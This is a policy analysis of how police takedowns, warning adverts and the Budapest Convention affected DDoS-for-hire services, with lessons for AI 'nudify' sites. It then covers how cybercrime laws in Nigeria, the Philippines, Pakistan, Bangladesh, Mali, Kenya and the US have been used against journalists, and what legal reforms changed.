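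The United States serves as an imperfect control group here. The adverts cost only a few thousand pounds. Collier and colleagues suggest that they stopped new customers from starting. Booter users widely believed that the services were legal in practice, and the adverts corrected this belief before the user had bought anything. If so, the adverts worked without making anyone think arrest was more likely.

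Other countries copied the idea, with disappointing results. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, evaluated seven campaigns in the Netherlands, Denmark, Finland, Norway, Portugal and Sweden in 2021 and 2022. They used difference-in-differences, comparing attacks before and during each campaign with attacks over the same period in similar European countries that ran no adverts. This removes any change that affected both groups equally, such as a school holiday. Five campaigns had no significant effect. Attacks fell by 36% during the Portuguese campaign and rose by 30% during the second Dutch one.

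Even if the adverts did nothing, seven tests at the 5% threshold would have about a 30% chance of producing at least one significant result. Two significant results in opposite directions therefore look much like noise. The test was also somewhat insensitive, because adverts reach attackers in a country while the decoys record victims there. In one booter's records, only 48% of attacks on the Netherlands came from the Netherlands, so a campaign that stopped half of all Dutch customers would have cut attacks on Dutch targets by only about a quarter.

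Other police work may partly explain the British result. In the same period, the NCA was visiting suspected booter customers at home and running workshops for them, and Moneva and Leukfeldt suggest that the visits, or the visits and adverts together, caused the fall. They also suggest that the original finding may not have been robust. The British adverts got about 12,700 views and 517 clicks in their first month. With so few views and clicks, they could have flattened a national trend only if a few hundred new customers were responsible for most of the growth. This is possible because one subscription can buy a month of attacks, but seven later campaigns did not provide convincing evidence for it.

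Randomised experiments avoid most of these problems. In a 2014 study by the criminologist David Maimon and colleagues, people who broke into decoy computers were randomly assigned to see a warning banner or no message. The warning didn't reduce the number of break-ins, but intruders who saw it stayed for less time. Moneva and Leukfeldt's summary of later tests shows the same pattern. Experiments published in 2015 and 2020 found no effect on the number of first or repeat intrusions, and another from 2015 found that warnings shortened visits.

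Many of the "intruders" may have been automated programs, which don't read warnings, and this would hide an effect on humans. A warning that appears after someone has broken in also comes late. In a 2021 experiment, Prichard and colleagues showed warnings to people on their way to a website that advertised "barely legal" pornography, and some versions halved the number of visits. Those visitors were ordinary internet users who had not yet done anything and lost nothing by turning back.

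### The seizures of 2022 and 2023

In December 2022 the FBI, the NCA and the Dutch police began the largest campaign yet against booters. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied it with far more data than anyone had in 2019. The data came from two networks of decoys, attack alerts from the security company Netscout, the weekly totals of 207 booters, and messages from a hacking forum and Telegram. Police also redirected visitors from the seized sites to a warning page hosted by the researchers, which logged 20.7 million requests.

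In December, the police seized 49 domain names belonging to 48 booters, about half of all booters then operating. They chose the targets with help from independent researchers, who tested working booters and ranked them by the number of attacks they sold. The police went after the largest sellers they could reach, which is the opposite of what the discretion hypothesis predicts.

Of the 48 booters, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. Most kept the old name and changed only the ending of the address, for example from .com to .net. In May 2023 the police seized 13 more domains from 11 booters, including nine booters they had already targeted in December. All 11 returned, with a median delay of 42 hours.

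Traffic to the first group of revived sites was 80–90% below its earlier level, and the second group attracted almost nobody. Three quarters of the internet addresses that reached the warning page had tried only one seized site, so many users apparently knew of only one booter. Only 2–3% of visits came through public proxies or virtual private networks, and none came through Tor, a network that hides the user's location. Police who had seized a booter site could therefore identify its customers more easily than one might expect.

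Global attacks fell by 20–40% after the December seizures and recovered in about six weeks. Averaged over a year, that is a fall of 2–5%. The May seizures had no clear effect. This may be partly because the two biggest booters, which accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks, survived both waves. Much of the recovery came from new small booters.

Even the December figure may overstate the effect of the police operation. Attacks sometimes drop around Christmas anyway, so Vu and colleagues ran the same calculation for Christmas 2021, when there was no operation. The table converts their estimates to percentages.

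| Source of the count | Christmas 2022, after the seizures | Christmas 2021, no seizures |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge decoys | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot, a second network of decoys | −43% | +24% (not significant) |
| Netscout alerts, attacks of the type booters usually sell | −16% | −18% |
| Booters' own totals | −13% | −9% (not significant) |

In the Cambridge and Netscout data, a Christmas without seizures was about as quiet as one with 49, though the other two sources suggest that the seizures had a real effect. Vu and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound because the usual Christmas lull may explain part of the fall. The 2019 study has a similar weakness, because all three Christmases in its data fell in the weeks after one of the five events, leaving its model no undisturbed Christmas for comparison. This casts some doubt on the 32% fall after the FBI operation, though a Christmas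 lull is unlikely to last ten weeks. The problem matters less for Webstresser, which police closed in April.

The NCA also set up fake booters, which looked real until a customer registered and saw a warning. They drew about 7,000 visits in two months and then went quiet. The NCA wanted to make customers suspicious of every booter, which can work even on people who never visit a fake one. On Hack Forums, users who had once dismissed British police as incapable now talked about the risk of arrest, and far fewer believed that booters were legal. Two operators openly gave up, offering their websites for sale or looking for freelance work, and 21 others never returned. One wrote on Telegram, in the researchers' paraphrase, that the illegal income was "risky and unsustainable". These reactions fit the classic idea of deterrence, although the effect on sellers was clearer than the effect on the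 number of attacks.

In *Taking Down Booters*, a post on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper, the same researchers defend short disruptions. Attacks cluster in school holidays, so disrupting booters for six weeks at Christmas spares more victims than doing so when attacks are less frequent. They would also consider it a success if booters became a niche service for committed criminals instead of a casual tool for teenagers.

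Police have since put more weight on the customers. In a joint action week in April 2026, authorities from 21 countries sent over 75,000 warnings to people they had identified as booter users, arrested four people and took down 53 domains, according to FastNetMon's *Europol-backed Operation PowerOFF targets DDoS-for-hire ecosystem, contacts 75,000+ users*. They had also seized booters' databases, which presumably identified the users. Constantinescu (2026), in *Operation PowerOFF warns 75,000 DDoS users as 53 domains go dark*, also reports 25 search warrants. The authorities sent more than 100 times as many warnings as the British adverts received clicks in their first month, so the operation should be a much better test of whether warnings work once researchers have the attack counts for 2026.

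### A treaty and the attacks that moved

Booter studies measure the effects of individual police operations. Hui, Kim and Wang (2017), in *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation*, tested whether a country suffers fewer attacks after it begins to enforce the Budapest Convention. They used data on attacks in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. The attackers forged random return addresses, so the victims' computers sent replies all over the internet, and researchers could count the victims by monitoring unused addresses.

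Enforcing the treaty cut attacks by at least 11.8%. Of the 23 countries that enforced it, 12 had made reservations, opting out of particular clauses. According to HKUST, the Hong Kong university where one of the researchers works, attacks fell by up to 68.7% in countries without reservations and did not fall in countries with them. The reservation that stood out was a refusal to preserve stored data for other countries. Quick preservation could have saved the logs in Ana's case, and its apparent importance supports the idea that online offenders benefit more from slow evidence gathering than from short sentences.

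The estimated reduction in attacks also grew with each year of membership, from 19% in the first year to 24% in the second, 38% in the third and 67% in the fourth. A gradual rise would make sense if police need practice with the new channels, but only countries that joined early could reach a fourth year before the data ended, and they may have differed from the rest. When split by calendar year, the same data show 28% more attacks in member countries in 2004, no clear change in 2005 and falls of 22–34% after that. The size of the effect depends on how the data are divided, although most of the estimates show a reduction.

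Posts the researchers collected from a hacking forum show that some attackers did think about borders. "Try to use a proxy from a different country," one advised in 2009, because a foreign company would not have to hand over the user's address. When somebody asked in 2010 whether denial-of-service attacks were illegal in Switzerland, another replied, "No one ever gets caught so it doesn't matter." People on such forums like to boast, so their posts are weak evidence of what they did.

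*Cyber Attacks* (Wang and Kim, 2009) studied 62 countries from 2003 to 2007 and found that joining the Convention on Cybercrime reduced attacks originating in a country by about 16–25%. If that is right, part of the benefit goes to victims in other countries.

Hui and colleagues also found that some attacks moved to countries outside the treaty, which suffered more attacks if many of their network connections ran to member countries. This displacement makes the 11.8% figure hard to interpret. If two countries each suffer 100 attacks, one joins the treaty, and attackers move six attacks to the other, the member has 94 and the non-member 106. That is a gap of 11% with no fall in the worldwide total. Displacement probably doesn't explain the whole effect, since Wang and Kim found fewer attacks coming from member countries, but the worldwide benefit is probably smaller than the gap between members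 and non-members.

In the same data, countries that passed more cybercrime laws of their own tended to have fewer victims, even apart from the treaty. But when the comparison was limited to countries that joined in 2006 and countries that had not joined, the link with domestic laws was no longer statistically significant, while the estimated effect of the treaty grew to 44%. Police cooperation is therefore a better-supported explanation for the decline than domestic laws.

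In a 2013 working paper covering 240 countries over five years, the same researchers, Hui and colleagues, had found instead that enforcing the convention raised the intensity of attacks by 43–52% and did not significantly reduce a country's chance of being attacked at all. They attributed the increase to a failure of marginal deterrence, after testing and rejecting other explanations, such as defiance by angry attackers.

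Both papers could be right if they measure different things. For example, a country might have 100 victims a day, each attacked at a strength of 10, before it joins the treaty. If attackers who can only manage small targets then give up, leaving 88 victims, and the others strike at a strength of 15, the number of victims falls by 12%, intensity rises by 50%, and the total volume of attack rises by about a third. Such a treaty would help most potential victims but hurt the few whom serious attackers chose. If "intensity" in the working paper mainly reflects the number of victims, the two results conflict, and the 2017 paper deserves more weight because it is later and adjusts for each country's own trend and for domestic laws. It also finds a rise in 2004 followed by falls from 2006, which suggests that the result is sensitive to the years and countries in the sample.

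### Drug markets and ransomware

Booter customers may be unusually easy to discourage. Customers of websites that sell illegal drugs make a useful comparison because they also buy from anonymous sellers online but usually know that they are breaking the law. Collier and colleagues summarise a study by Décary-Hétu and Giommoni of Operation Onymous, an international police action against these websites in 2014. The number of active dealers fell for around two months, and drug consumption fell less. The operation had no observable long-term effect on the trade, so the disruption lasted about as long as it did with booters.

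The evidence on sentences is less encouraging. Isak Ladegaard found that revenue in online drug markets appeared to rise after high-profile judgments, and new customers may have learned from the publicity that such markets existed. News coverage of a trial over an AI tool that digitally undresses people could also attract new users, particularly if reporters name the tool.

Ransomware gangs can also return quickly. LockBit, one of the most notorious, was back a week after an international police operation against it, according to Vu and colleagues. A gang that earns millions has a strong incentive to rebuild. Most booters earn very little, which probably explains why nearly half of those seized in December 2022 never came back.

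### What could carry over to AI tools

Websites and apps that undress people in photographs are the kind of AI misuse most like booters. They sell a cheap service to people who couldn't do the work themselves, and they need to advertise. Many also depend on ordinary companies for domain names and payments. If police seized several at once, past booter takedowns suggest that many would return within days but most of their customers wouldn't follow. Total use would probably fall for weeks and then recover. It would make sense to seize the sites together, shortly before a period of high demand, and to ask search engines to remove the replacements. The NCA sent Google at least 25 removal requests about booters in 2024, and booters have now almost vanished from search results.

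The making of fake nude images could recover from a takedown more quickly than booter attacks do. Somebody who loses access to a booter can't easily assemble a network of hijacked computers, but somebody who loses a "nudify" site can download an image model and run it at home, or try a general-purpose generator with weak safeguards. Setting up a model takes some skill, though, and most booter customers didn't even hide their internet address. A 15-year-old who wants a picture of a classmate is probably no more determined than they were, but a careful offender who makes images to sell may be.

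A short dip may also prevent more harm with deepfakes than it did with booters, because a fake nude can circulate for years, while a denial-of-service attack ends in minutes. If a boy who is angry with a classmate can't find a working site in December and has lost interest by February, he never makes the image. For both booters and deepfake sites, it is unknown how many would-be users give up and how many just wait.

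When a mainstream product supplies the images, as Grok did, the closest parallel is Hack Forums. One identifiable company controls the supply and has something to lose, so officials don't have to trace thousands of users. A credible threat against the company may achieve more than prosecuting many of its customers.

Warnings seem worth trying on people who search for tools that undress people in photographs, because these searchers resemble the visitors in Prichard's experiment. But the British adverts, if they worked, probably worked by correcting the belief that booters were legal. Most of the Korean pupils surveyed in 2024 already called sexual deepfakes a crime, so they may learn nothing new from an advert that repeats this. They might learn more from one explaining that such sites keep customer records and that police have seized similar records. A government could test both messages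 cheaply by showing them in randomly chosen regions and comparing how many people in each region then visit the sites.

The treaty studies are relevant when the offender or the service is abroad, but hardly at all when a pupil makes a fake nude of a schoolmate. They are also of little use for understanding voice-cloning fraud, which involves professional criminals and large sums. People who use AI to break into companies for money are likely to behave more like LockBit than like a booter's customers. Neither the booter studies nor the drug-market study found that heavier sentences reliably reduced offending, so legislators who raise the maximum sentence for deepfakes can't cite this record in support.

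Deepfakes also have no equivalent of the decoy machines, because someone can make a fake nude on a private account without leaving a trace that outsiders can count. Officials who want to know whether a takedown worked will probably have to rely on visits to the websites. That measure would have misled them about booters, since visits to the revived booters stayed 80–90% below the old level while attacks returned to normal in six weeks.

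## Cybercrime prosecutions of journalists and what legal reform changed

The discretion hypothesis is about whom the authorities prosecute, whereas attack counts measure how much people offend. The most detailed public records of whom they prosecute come from press-freedom groups, which track cases against journalists and other critics. These records show how such cases begin and end and whether they stop after a reform, but not what share of all cybercrime cases they make up.

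Journalists probably make up a small share of those prosecuted for cybercrime in Nigeria. At least 29 journalists faced prosecution under the country's Cybercrimes Act between 2015 and October 2024, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Nigeria police charge 4 journalists with cybercrimes for corruption reporting* (2024). Nigeria's main anti-fraud agency reported more than 4,000 convictions in 2024, many of them for online fraud. However, one arrest can frighten many reporters, so the number of cases understates the effect on the press.

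### What the 30 laws have in common

The 30 laws that Brouillette and colleagues reviewed come from Africa, Latin America, Asia and the Middle East. The researchers picked countries that were increasingly turning these laws on reporters, so the sample leans towards the worst laws. All 30 banned "false news" in vague terms and included an offence of "cyberterrorism", often with no clear definition. Some of the false-news bans began as emergency measures during the Covid-19 pandemic that governments later made permanent.

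Article 30 of Nicaragua's 2020 cybercrime law punishes false information that causes "alarm, fear, or anxiety in the population" with three to five years in prison or a fine. Prosecutors need to show only that a statement was false and that it worried people, so almost any mistaken report about a bank or an epidemic could be prosecuted.

Many of the laws also extend libel, sedition and blasphemy offences to the internet, often with heavier penalties, as in Tunisia. Mali's 2019 law punishes online threats and insults with up to ten years in prison.

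Brouillette and colleagues report that human rights experts would prefer cybercrime laws to cover only cyber-dependent crimes, such as hacking. Taken literally, that advice would keep sexual deepfakes out of cybercrime laws, and the review lists online violence against women among the subjects that can lead to abuse of these laws. England and South Korea put their deepfake offences in their legislation on sexual crimes instead. Reporting on a minister's contracts cannot fall under those offences, because they require a sexual image of a person who did not consent. Precise wording probably protects the press better than limiting cybercrime laws to cyber-dependent crimes.

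### The Philippines: many complaints, few convictions

The Philippines' Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012 applied the definition of libel in the country's 1930s penal code to computers and raised the penalty by one degree. Under the usual reading of the code, the maximum prison sentence is now eight years for libel online and a little over four for libel in print, though Brouillette and colleagues give 12 and six years.

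The best-known defendant is Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner who co-founded the news site Rappler. In May 2012, four months before the act became law, Rappler published an article that linked a businessman to a Supreme Court judge. In 2014 Rappler corrected a spelling mistake in the article. A Manila court treated the corrected page as a new publication and convicted Ressa and the article's author, Reynaldo Santos Jr., in June 2020. The Court of Appeals upheld the verdict and gave complainants 15 years to bring a cyber libel case, up from the 12 years the trial court had allowed.

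Few cases get as far as hers. Rappler obtained figures from the justice department for all 3,770 cyber libel cases filed by May 2022:

| Status in May 2022 | Cases |
|---|---|
| Pending before prosecutors | 1,240 |
| Pending in court | 1,317 |
| Dismissed | 1,131 |
| Withdrawn, or resolved by prosecutors | 66 |
| Acquittal | 4 |
| Conviction | 12 |

Of the 1,213 cases that had ended, 93% were dismissed and 1% resulted in conviction. The conviction rate among cases that reached a verdict was 75%. Rappler found that the number of convictions had risen to 18 out of 3,809 cases by November 2022.

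Three of the first 12 convictions were of journalists, although it is unclear whether the department was counting people or cases. Journalists are a small minority of those accused. The national journalists' union knew of 56 who had faced libel suits, only ten of them for cyber libel. Most of the other complaints presumably came out of private quarrels. These quarrels made up 20% of the cybercrimes that police investigated and took up time that officers could have spent on hackers. Deterrence theory predicts this problem, in which easy cases take time away from harder ones.

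Politicians also file complaints, including those in the opposition. In an undated statement, the National Bureau of Investigation (NBI) named Leni Robredo, then vice-president and leader of the opposition, and Senator Bong Go, an ally of President Rodrigo Duterte, among its complainants. A list of sources compiled by VERA Files, a fact-checking group, includes several cases that mayors and other local officials brought against small radio stations and newspapers. Officials can also be defendants, as in April 2025, when a court convicted Manuel Mamba, the outgoing governor of Cagayan, over remarks about the president's chief legal counsel.

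### Nigeria: the cyberstalking clause

Section 24 of Nigeria's Cybercrimes Act originally made it a crime to send false information online to cause "annoyance", among other things. In 2019, for example, the authorities charged the publisher Agba Jalingo after he accused a state governor of corruption. A court later acquitted him, according to the Columbia Journalism Review article *How Anti-Cybercrime Laws Are Being Weaponized to Repress Journalism* (2025).

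Such a charge can last for years, as it has for Daniel Ojukwu, who works for the Foundation for Investigative Journalism (FIJ), a non-profit newsroom. He had reported that more than 147 million naira (about $109,000) of public money was mismanaged in the office of a presidential aide, Adejoke Orelope-Adefulire. In May 2024 armed police seized him in Lagos and held him for days, at first without telling him why. They released him after a public outcry. The office of the police chief then drew up 12 charges dated September 2024, but one of Ojukwu's lawyers told the Associated Press that FIJ did not learn of them until he was detained in November 2026 (ABC News, *Nigerian court orders journalist kept in custody, renewing concerns over freedom*, 2026).

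On 10 November 2026 a federal court in Abuja sent Ojukwu to prison to await a bail hearing. At the next hearing, on 1 December, he collapsed in court. Fisayo Soyombo, FIJ's founder, had come voluntarily, and the judge jailed him as well, saying that she did not consider bail before hearing witnesses (CPJ, 2026, *Nigeria Remands FIJ Founder Fisayo Soyombo As Reporter Daniel Ojukwu Remains Detained*). The lawyer Olufunke Adeoye objected in an opinion piece that the law guaranteed both men a bail hearing (Adeoye, 2026, *Daniel Ojukwu and Fisayo Soyombo*).

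By then prosecutors had cut the charges to five counts of cyberstalking. They allege that FIJ's articles were meant to put Orelope-Adefulire in fear of death, violence or bodily harm. The only count that names Soyombo concerns another FIJ journalist's year-end review of officials linked to corruption scandals. Both men pleaded not guilty.

On 8 December the police dropped their objection to bail after the attorney-general intervened (Ede, 2026, *Court grants FIJ journalists Soyombo, Ojukwu bail as police withdraw objection*). The judge set bail for Soyombo and Ojukwu at 10 million naira each, about $7,400, and gave them 48 hours to meet the terms (Tsa, 2026, *Court grants FIJ journalists N10m bail each*). The intervention suggests that the government had doubts about keeping them in prison. The case may have been part of a central campaign against critics, or it may have come from an official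 with enough influence to get the police to act.

### Pakistan: a new offence beside an old one

Pakistan's Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act of 2016 (PECA) already had a cyberterrorism offence with a maximum sentence of 14 years in prison. The offence covers content that creates "fear, panic, or insecurity in the government", and the authorities used it in 2019 to charge the journalist Shahzeb Jillani for reports on enforced disappearances.

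In early 2025 parliament added section 26A, which makes it a crime to spread information that a person knows or believes to be false and that is likely to cause public "fear, panic, disorder or unrest". The penalty is up to three years in prison, a fine of up to two million rupees (about $7,000) or both. The knowledge requirement would protect honest mistakes if police applied it before making an arrest. But no panic has to occur, and the authorities decide whether it was likely.

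Dawn (2026) reports that Freedom Network, a Pakistani press-freedom group, verified 129 violations against journalists and media between April 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 58 were legal cases, mostly under PECA. The group did not publish a comparable breakdown for the period before section 26A, so these figures alone do not show that the new offence increased prosecutions.

In January 2026, an Islamabad court convicted the most prominent defendants, human rights lawyers Imaan Mazari and Hadi Ali Chattha, over social media posts. Each received ten years for cyberterrorism and five for glorifying an offence, both older offences, and two under section 26A, which the amendment added. The sentences run at the same time, so the amendment did not lengthen their prison terms.

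In November 2026 Pakistani authorities also detained Shahid Maitla, a former television anchor, for alleging that a former prime minister was corrupt. CPJ's list of cybercrime cases includes an appeal to free him instead of sending him to Balochistan, a province with an active insurgency.

### Bangladesh: what a case database shows

Bangladesh has the best data on who the defendants are. Its Digital Security Act of 2018 criminalized defamation, offending religious feeling and damaging "law and order", and let police search and arrest without a warrant. The Centre for Governance Studies, a think tank in Dhaka, built a database of cases from press reports, lawyers and the families of the accused. Over the act's five years, the Centre counted 1,436 cases, 4,520 accused people and 1,549 arrests.

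The researchers could identify the occupation of 1,534 of the accused, of whom 32% were politicians and 29% were journalists. Both shares are probably lower among all the accused, because a newspaper is more likely to report the arrest of a journalist than of a shopkeeper. If none of the people with unknown occupations were journalists, journalists would make up 10% of all the accused. Many cases are also missing from the database. The law minister told parliament that complainants had filed 7,001 cases by the end of January 2023, almost five times as many as the researchers found over a longer period.

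Even 10% is far above journalists' share of the population. Most of the complainants whom the researchers could identify as politicians belonged to the Awami League, then the ruling party.

Police arrested the writer Mushtaq Ahmed, one of the accused, in May 2020 over Facebook posts that criticised the government's response to the pandemic. Courts refused him bail six times, and he died in prison in February 2021 without standing trial.

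In August 2024, after protesters had overthrown the Awami League government, the law ministry counted 5,818 pending cases under the 2018 act, its predecessor and its successor. It classified 1,340 of them, or 23%, as cases about speech.

### Mali: how an article leaves the press law

Mali's press law of 2000 sets lighter penalties for journalists than they would face under ordinary criminal law. The 2019 cybercrime law removes that protection in many cases, according to CPJ's *In Mali, 2 more journalists arrested under cybercrime law for criticizing authorities* (2026). The cybercrime law exempts offences by the "press on the Internet" but doesn't define the term. In June 2026, a deputy prosecutor in the national cybercrime unit said he interprets this to mean that the press law applies to a defamatory newspaper article, but the cybercrime law applies if the article reaches social media and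 has consequences there.

On this reading, journalists lose their protection when a reader shares their work. In March 2026 a court sentenced Youssouf Sissoko to two years in prison for a newspaper commentary about the president of neighbouring Niger that had circulated on social media. At a media forum, the newspaper director Chahana Takiou told a prosecutor that Sissoko should have been tried under the press law. The cybercrime unit had Takiou arrested on 8 June, and he was jailed pending a trial set for 27 July. On 9 June the unit detained another newspaper director, Abdrahamane Keïta, who had said on television that insurgents controlled the northern city of Kidal. His trial was set for 17 August.

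### Punishment before a verdict

The table lists people whom the authorities held under cybercrime laws, with the time in custody and what happened next.

| Who | Country | Time held | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushtaq Ahmed | Bangladesh | Over nine months | Died in prison |
| Four journalists charged in September 2024 | Nigeria | Almost six months | Out-of-court settlement |
| Saint Mienpamo Onitsha | Nigeria | About four months | Bail |
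| Chahana Takiou | Mali | Seven weeks from arrest to the trial date | Trial set for July 2026 |
| Daniel Ojukwu, second detention | Nigeria | Four weeks | Bail, on conditions |
| Azuka Ogujiuba, second arrest | Nigeria | Three days | Took down the article and apologised |
| Sodeeq Atanda | Nigeria | 11 hours | Release without charge |

Press-freedom groups chose to publicise these cases, so the typical detention is probably shorter. The harm also went beyond detention. The News reports that police arrested Onitsha at gunpoint and flew him from his home state to Abuja. In Ogujiuba's case, they searched her phone and kept it for five days, during which they could have read her messages with sources. CPJ's *3 Nigerian journalists detained on cybercrime allegations, despite reform* (2025) describes her case and that of the publisher Tega Oghenedoro, who writes as Fejiro Oliver. A court granted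 Oliver bail in October 2025, but he stayed in prison because he could not provide the required 15 million naira bond (about $10,400) with two guarantors.

Acquittals give reporters little protection if most of their time in custody comes before a verdict. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a critical article brings a 5% chance of arrest, an arrest means 60 days in custody, and one arrested reporter in 100 later serves three years. The expected time in custody is 3 days per article before a verdict (5% × 60) and about half a day after it (5% × 1% × 1,095). If courts acquitted everyone, expected time in custody would fall by only about 15%.

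The threat of arrest is likely to deter reporters more than hackers, because reporters sign their work and custody begins on the day of the arrest. Solomon Okedara, a Nigerian digital rights lawyer, told CJR that prosecutors usually cannot prove the offence, but that a colleague's arrest can make other reporters drop a story. Ojukwu told the magazine that his first detention had only made him more determined. Reporters who gave up are less likely to give interviews, so his answer is weak evidence of how most reporters respond.

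Muiz Banire, a lead prosecution lawyer in the FIJ case, told CPJ that the two journalists could sue for damages if a court acquits them. This is much weaker than the automatic compensation Stigler favoured, because an acquitted defendant must pay for a second case.

### What happened when the laws became narrower

Nigeria's reform followed rulings in 2020 and 2022 in which the court of the West African regional bloc ECOWAS told the country to change the 2015 act. In February 2024 parliament removed "annoyance" and similar terms from section 24. The clause now covers pornographic messages and messages that the sender knows to be false and sends to cause a breakdown of law and order or a threat to life. The maximum sentence stayed at three years.

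The rate of prosecutions hardly changed after the amendment. CPJ counted at least 25 journalists prosecuted in the nearly nine years before it, or just under three a year, and five in the roughly 20 months after it, or three a year. These are small numbers, and CPJ doesn't hear about every case. A later CPJ figure of at least 15 since the amendment, as of December 2026, can't be compared with the 25 because it also includes people whom police detained but never charged.

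After the reform, prosecutors could still bring other charges. The five counts in the FIJ case rely on a clause of section 24 that parliament left unchanged, which covers messages that threaten or harass. Its maximum sentence is ten years, more than three times that of the clause parliament narrowed. Perhaps prosecutors would have used it anyway, but a partial reform can push them towards a heavier charge. In Oliver's case, the authorities used the criminal code, filing two defamation charges the day after he won bail on charges of cyberbullying and cyberstalking over Facebook posts about a governor and a senator.

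The amendment still had some value for defendants who reached court. *Nigeria's hydra-headed Cybercrime Act retains its venom despite amendment*, by the West African media-freedom group MFWA, acknowledges that prosecutors now have more to prove. Onitsha's lawyer planned to use the new wording to defend him, even though police had arrested Onitsha before the change, according to 21st Century Chronicle. But police can still arrest people before looking for proof. In January 2025 SERAP, a Nigerian rights group, asked the ECOWAS court to order the repeal or further amendment of section 24, according to Nairametrics' *SERAP asks ECOWAS Court to repeal Section 24 of Nigeria's Cybercrimes Act* (2025).

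Bangladesh has replaced its cybercrime law three times. Under section 57 of an older technology act, police sent 1,271 charge sheets to the cyber tribunal in Dhaka between 2013 and April 2018. Parliament repealed that section in 2018 and moved its contents into the Digital Security Act. In 2023 it passed the Cyber Security Act, which made defamation punishable by a fine instead of prison and made most offences bailable, but kept vague bans on hurting religious feeling and disrupting "communal harmony". Within a year, 275 speech cases were pending under the new act.

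The larger change came after an interim government took over in August 2024. It announced the withdrawal of the pending speech cases, and in May 2025 it issued an ordinance that dropped nine sections of the 2023 act. Meanwhile, complainants named more than 100 journalists, many of them seen as supporters of the old government, in criminal cases over the killing of protesters in 2024. Several spent months in prison on murder charges. Some of the accusations may have been warranted, but with so many journalists named, many complainants were probably retaliating for political reasons, which they could now do without a cybercrime law.

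In 2018 Kenya's High Court suspended 26 sections of the new Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act, including the false-news offences. In 2020 it upheld the act and lifted the suspension. Police soon used the false-news sections against the blogger Robert Alai, who had questioned official Covid-19 case numbers. When parliament widened the act's harassment offence in October 2025, the High Court suspended the new wording within days while it considered a challenge.

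Another Kenyan case shows that a law limited to hacking would not fully protect critics. In May 2025 police arrested Rose Njeri, a software developer who had built a website that helped people email parliament their objections to a finance bill. They held her for several days, and prosecutors charged her with interfering with a computer system, a cyber-dependent crime. In June a magistrate threw the case out because the charge sheet did not describe an offence. The offence's narrow wording helped end the case after three weeks, whereas a vague offence might have led to a long trial.

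Philippine judges have narrowed cyber libel without any change to the statute. In 2023 the Supreme Court gave complainants one year from discovering a post to bring a case, rejecting the far longer periods that lower courts had used. In November 2026 it acquitted a woman whom a lower court had convicted over Facebook posts criticising a town mayor. Newsbytes.PH's *SC clears woman of cyber libel over Facebook posts about Quezon mayor* (2026) reports that prosecutors must now prove "actual malice" when a post concerns an official's public conduct. Actual malice normally means the writer knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. *Actual malice must be proven in cyber libel cases vs gov't officials* (Uy, 2026) links the ruling to long-standing concerns about cases against journalists.

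The ruling may help people whose cases never reach a verdict, because Philippine prosecutors are supposed to drop complaints that have no reasonable certainty of conviction. In June 2026 they dropped a city official's complaint against the broadcaster Menzie Montes for this reason. The official had objected to his report on delayed scholarships, according to the Inquirer's *Prosecutors junk cyber libel, data privacy raps vs CDO journalist*. Defendants will still need a lawyer and face several months of worry, and no bill to decriminalise libel has become law, as Chambers' *From criminal penalties to civil remedies* notes.

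Legal reforms can also be reversed or ignored. Niger removed prison sentences for online defamation and insult, but the general who seized power in 2023 later restored them. In 2015 India's Supreme Court struck down section 66A of the Information Technology Act, which had punished "grossly offensive" messages, but police kept using it. In 2021 campaigners told the court that 745 cases under the section were still pending in 11 states.

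### The American limits on hacking charges

In 2021 the US Supreme Court narrowed the country's main hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which punishes anyone who "exceeds authorized access" to a computer. A jury had convicted Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, of hacking because he took money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use for work. The Court overturned his conviction by six votes to three. It held that a person breaks this part of the law only by entering areas of a computer that are off limits to them, not by using permitted access for a bad purpose. The majority warned that the government's reading would have criminalised "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity", such as reading the news on a work laptop.

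In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people who probe computer systems in good faith to find and fix security flaws. The policy doesn't protect anyone who uses a flaw for extortion, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent private companies from suing. Its effect is hard to measure because cases that prosecutors decline usually leave no public record.

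Journalists in the United States have also faced computer crime accusations at the state level. In October 2021 Missouri's governor, Mike Parson, threatened to prosecute a newspaper reporter who had found teachers' social security numbers in the source code of a public web page. A county prosecutor declined to bring charges four months later. In August 2023 police in Marion, Kansas, raided a local newspaper and seized its computers, citing state laws on identity theft and computer crime after a reporter had looked up a driving record. As in Nigeria, the harm occurred before any court examined the accusation, but in Kansas the county attorney withdrew the warrant in less than a week.

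Federal prosecutors still bring charges against journalists. In 2024 a grand jury indicted Tim Burke, a Florida media consultant and journalist, under hacking and wiretapping laws for obtaining unaired Fox News footage. Prosecutors said he had used login details without permission, and his lawyers replied that the video streams were open to anybody who had the address. Since the Van Buren ruling, the argument in such a case is about whether access was restricted, which a court can settle with evidence.

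### Would these governments jail critics anyway?

Defenders of cybercrime laws can argue that a government determined to silence a reporter will find some law to use. Much of the record supports them. In the Philippine union's figures, 46 of the 56 journalists who faced libel suits were sued for ordinary libel. Oliver's second set of charges and the Bangladeshi murder cases had nothing to do with computers. CPJ's census found 361 journalists in prison worldwide in December 2024, and more than 60% faced broad anti-state charges such as terrorism. The harshest governments seem to rely mainly on national security law.

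A cybercrime statute matters more where courts and prosecutors have some independence, because officials there need a legal ground that will hold up at least until the first hearing. Mali is probably the clearest evidence that such a law can give prosecutors more options. The same article there falls under a lenient press law, or under the much harsher cybercrime law if someone shares it online, and the authorities openly fight to keep that choice.

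Cybercrime laws also give police surveillance powers that criminal libel laws do not, and these powers threaten sources who never published anything. Section 38 of Nigeria's act requires phone and internet companies to give the police access to communications data without a prior court order. Police there have used call records to track down and arrest journalists, and the 2024 amendment did not add an explicit warrant requirement, according to 21st Century Chronicle. Tanzania's 2015 act similarly lets the authorities demand data without a judge's approval. Jordan's 2023 law sets a prison term of up to six months for masking an internet address to commit or hide a crime.

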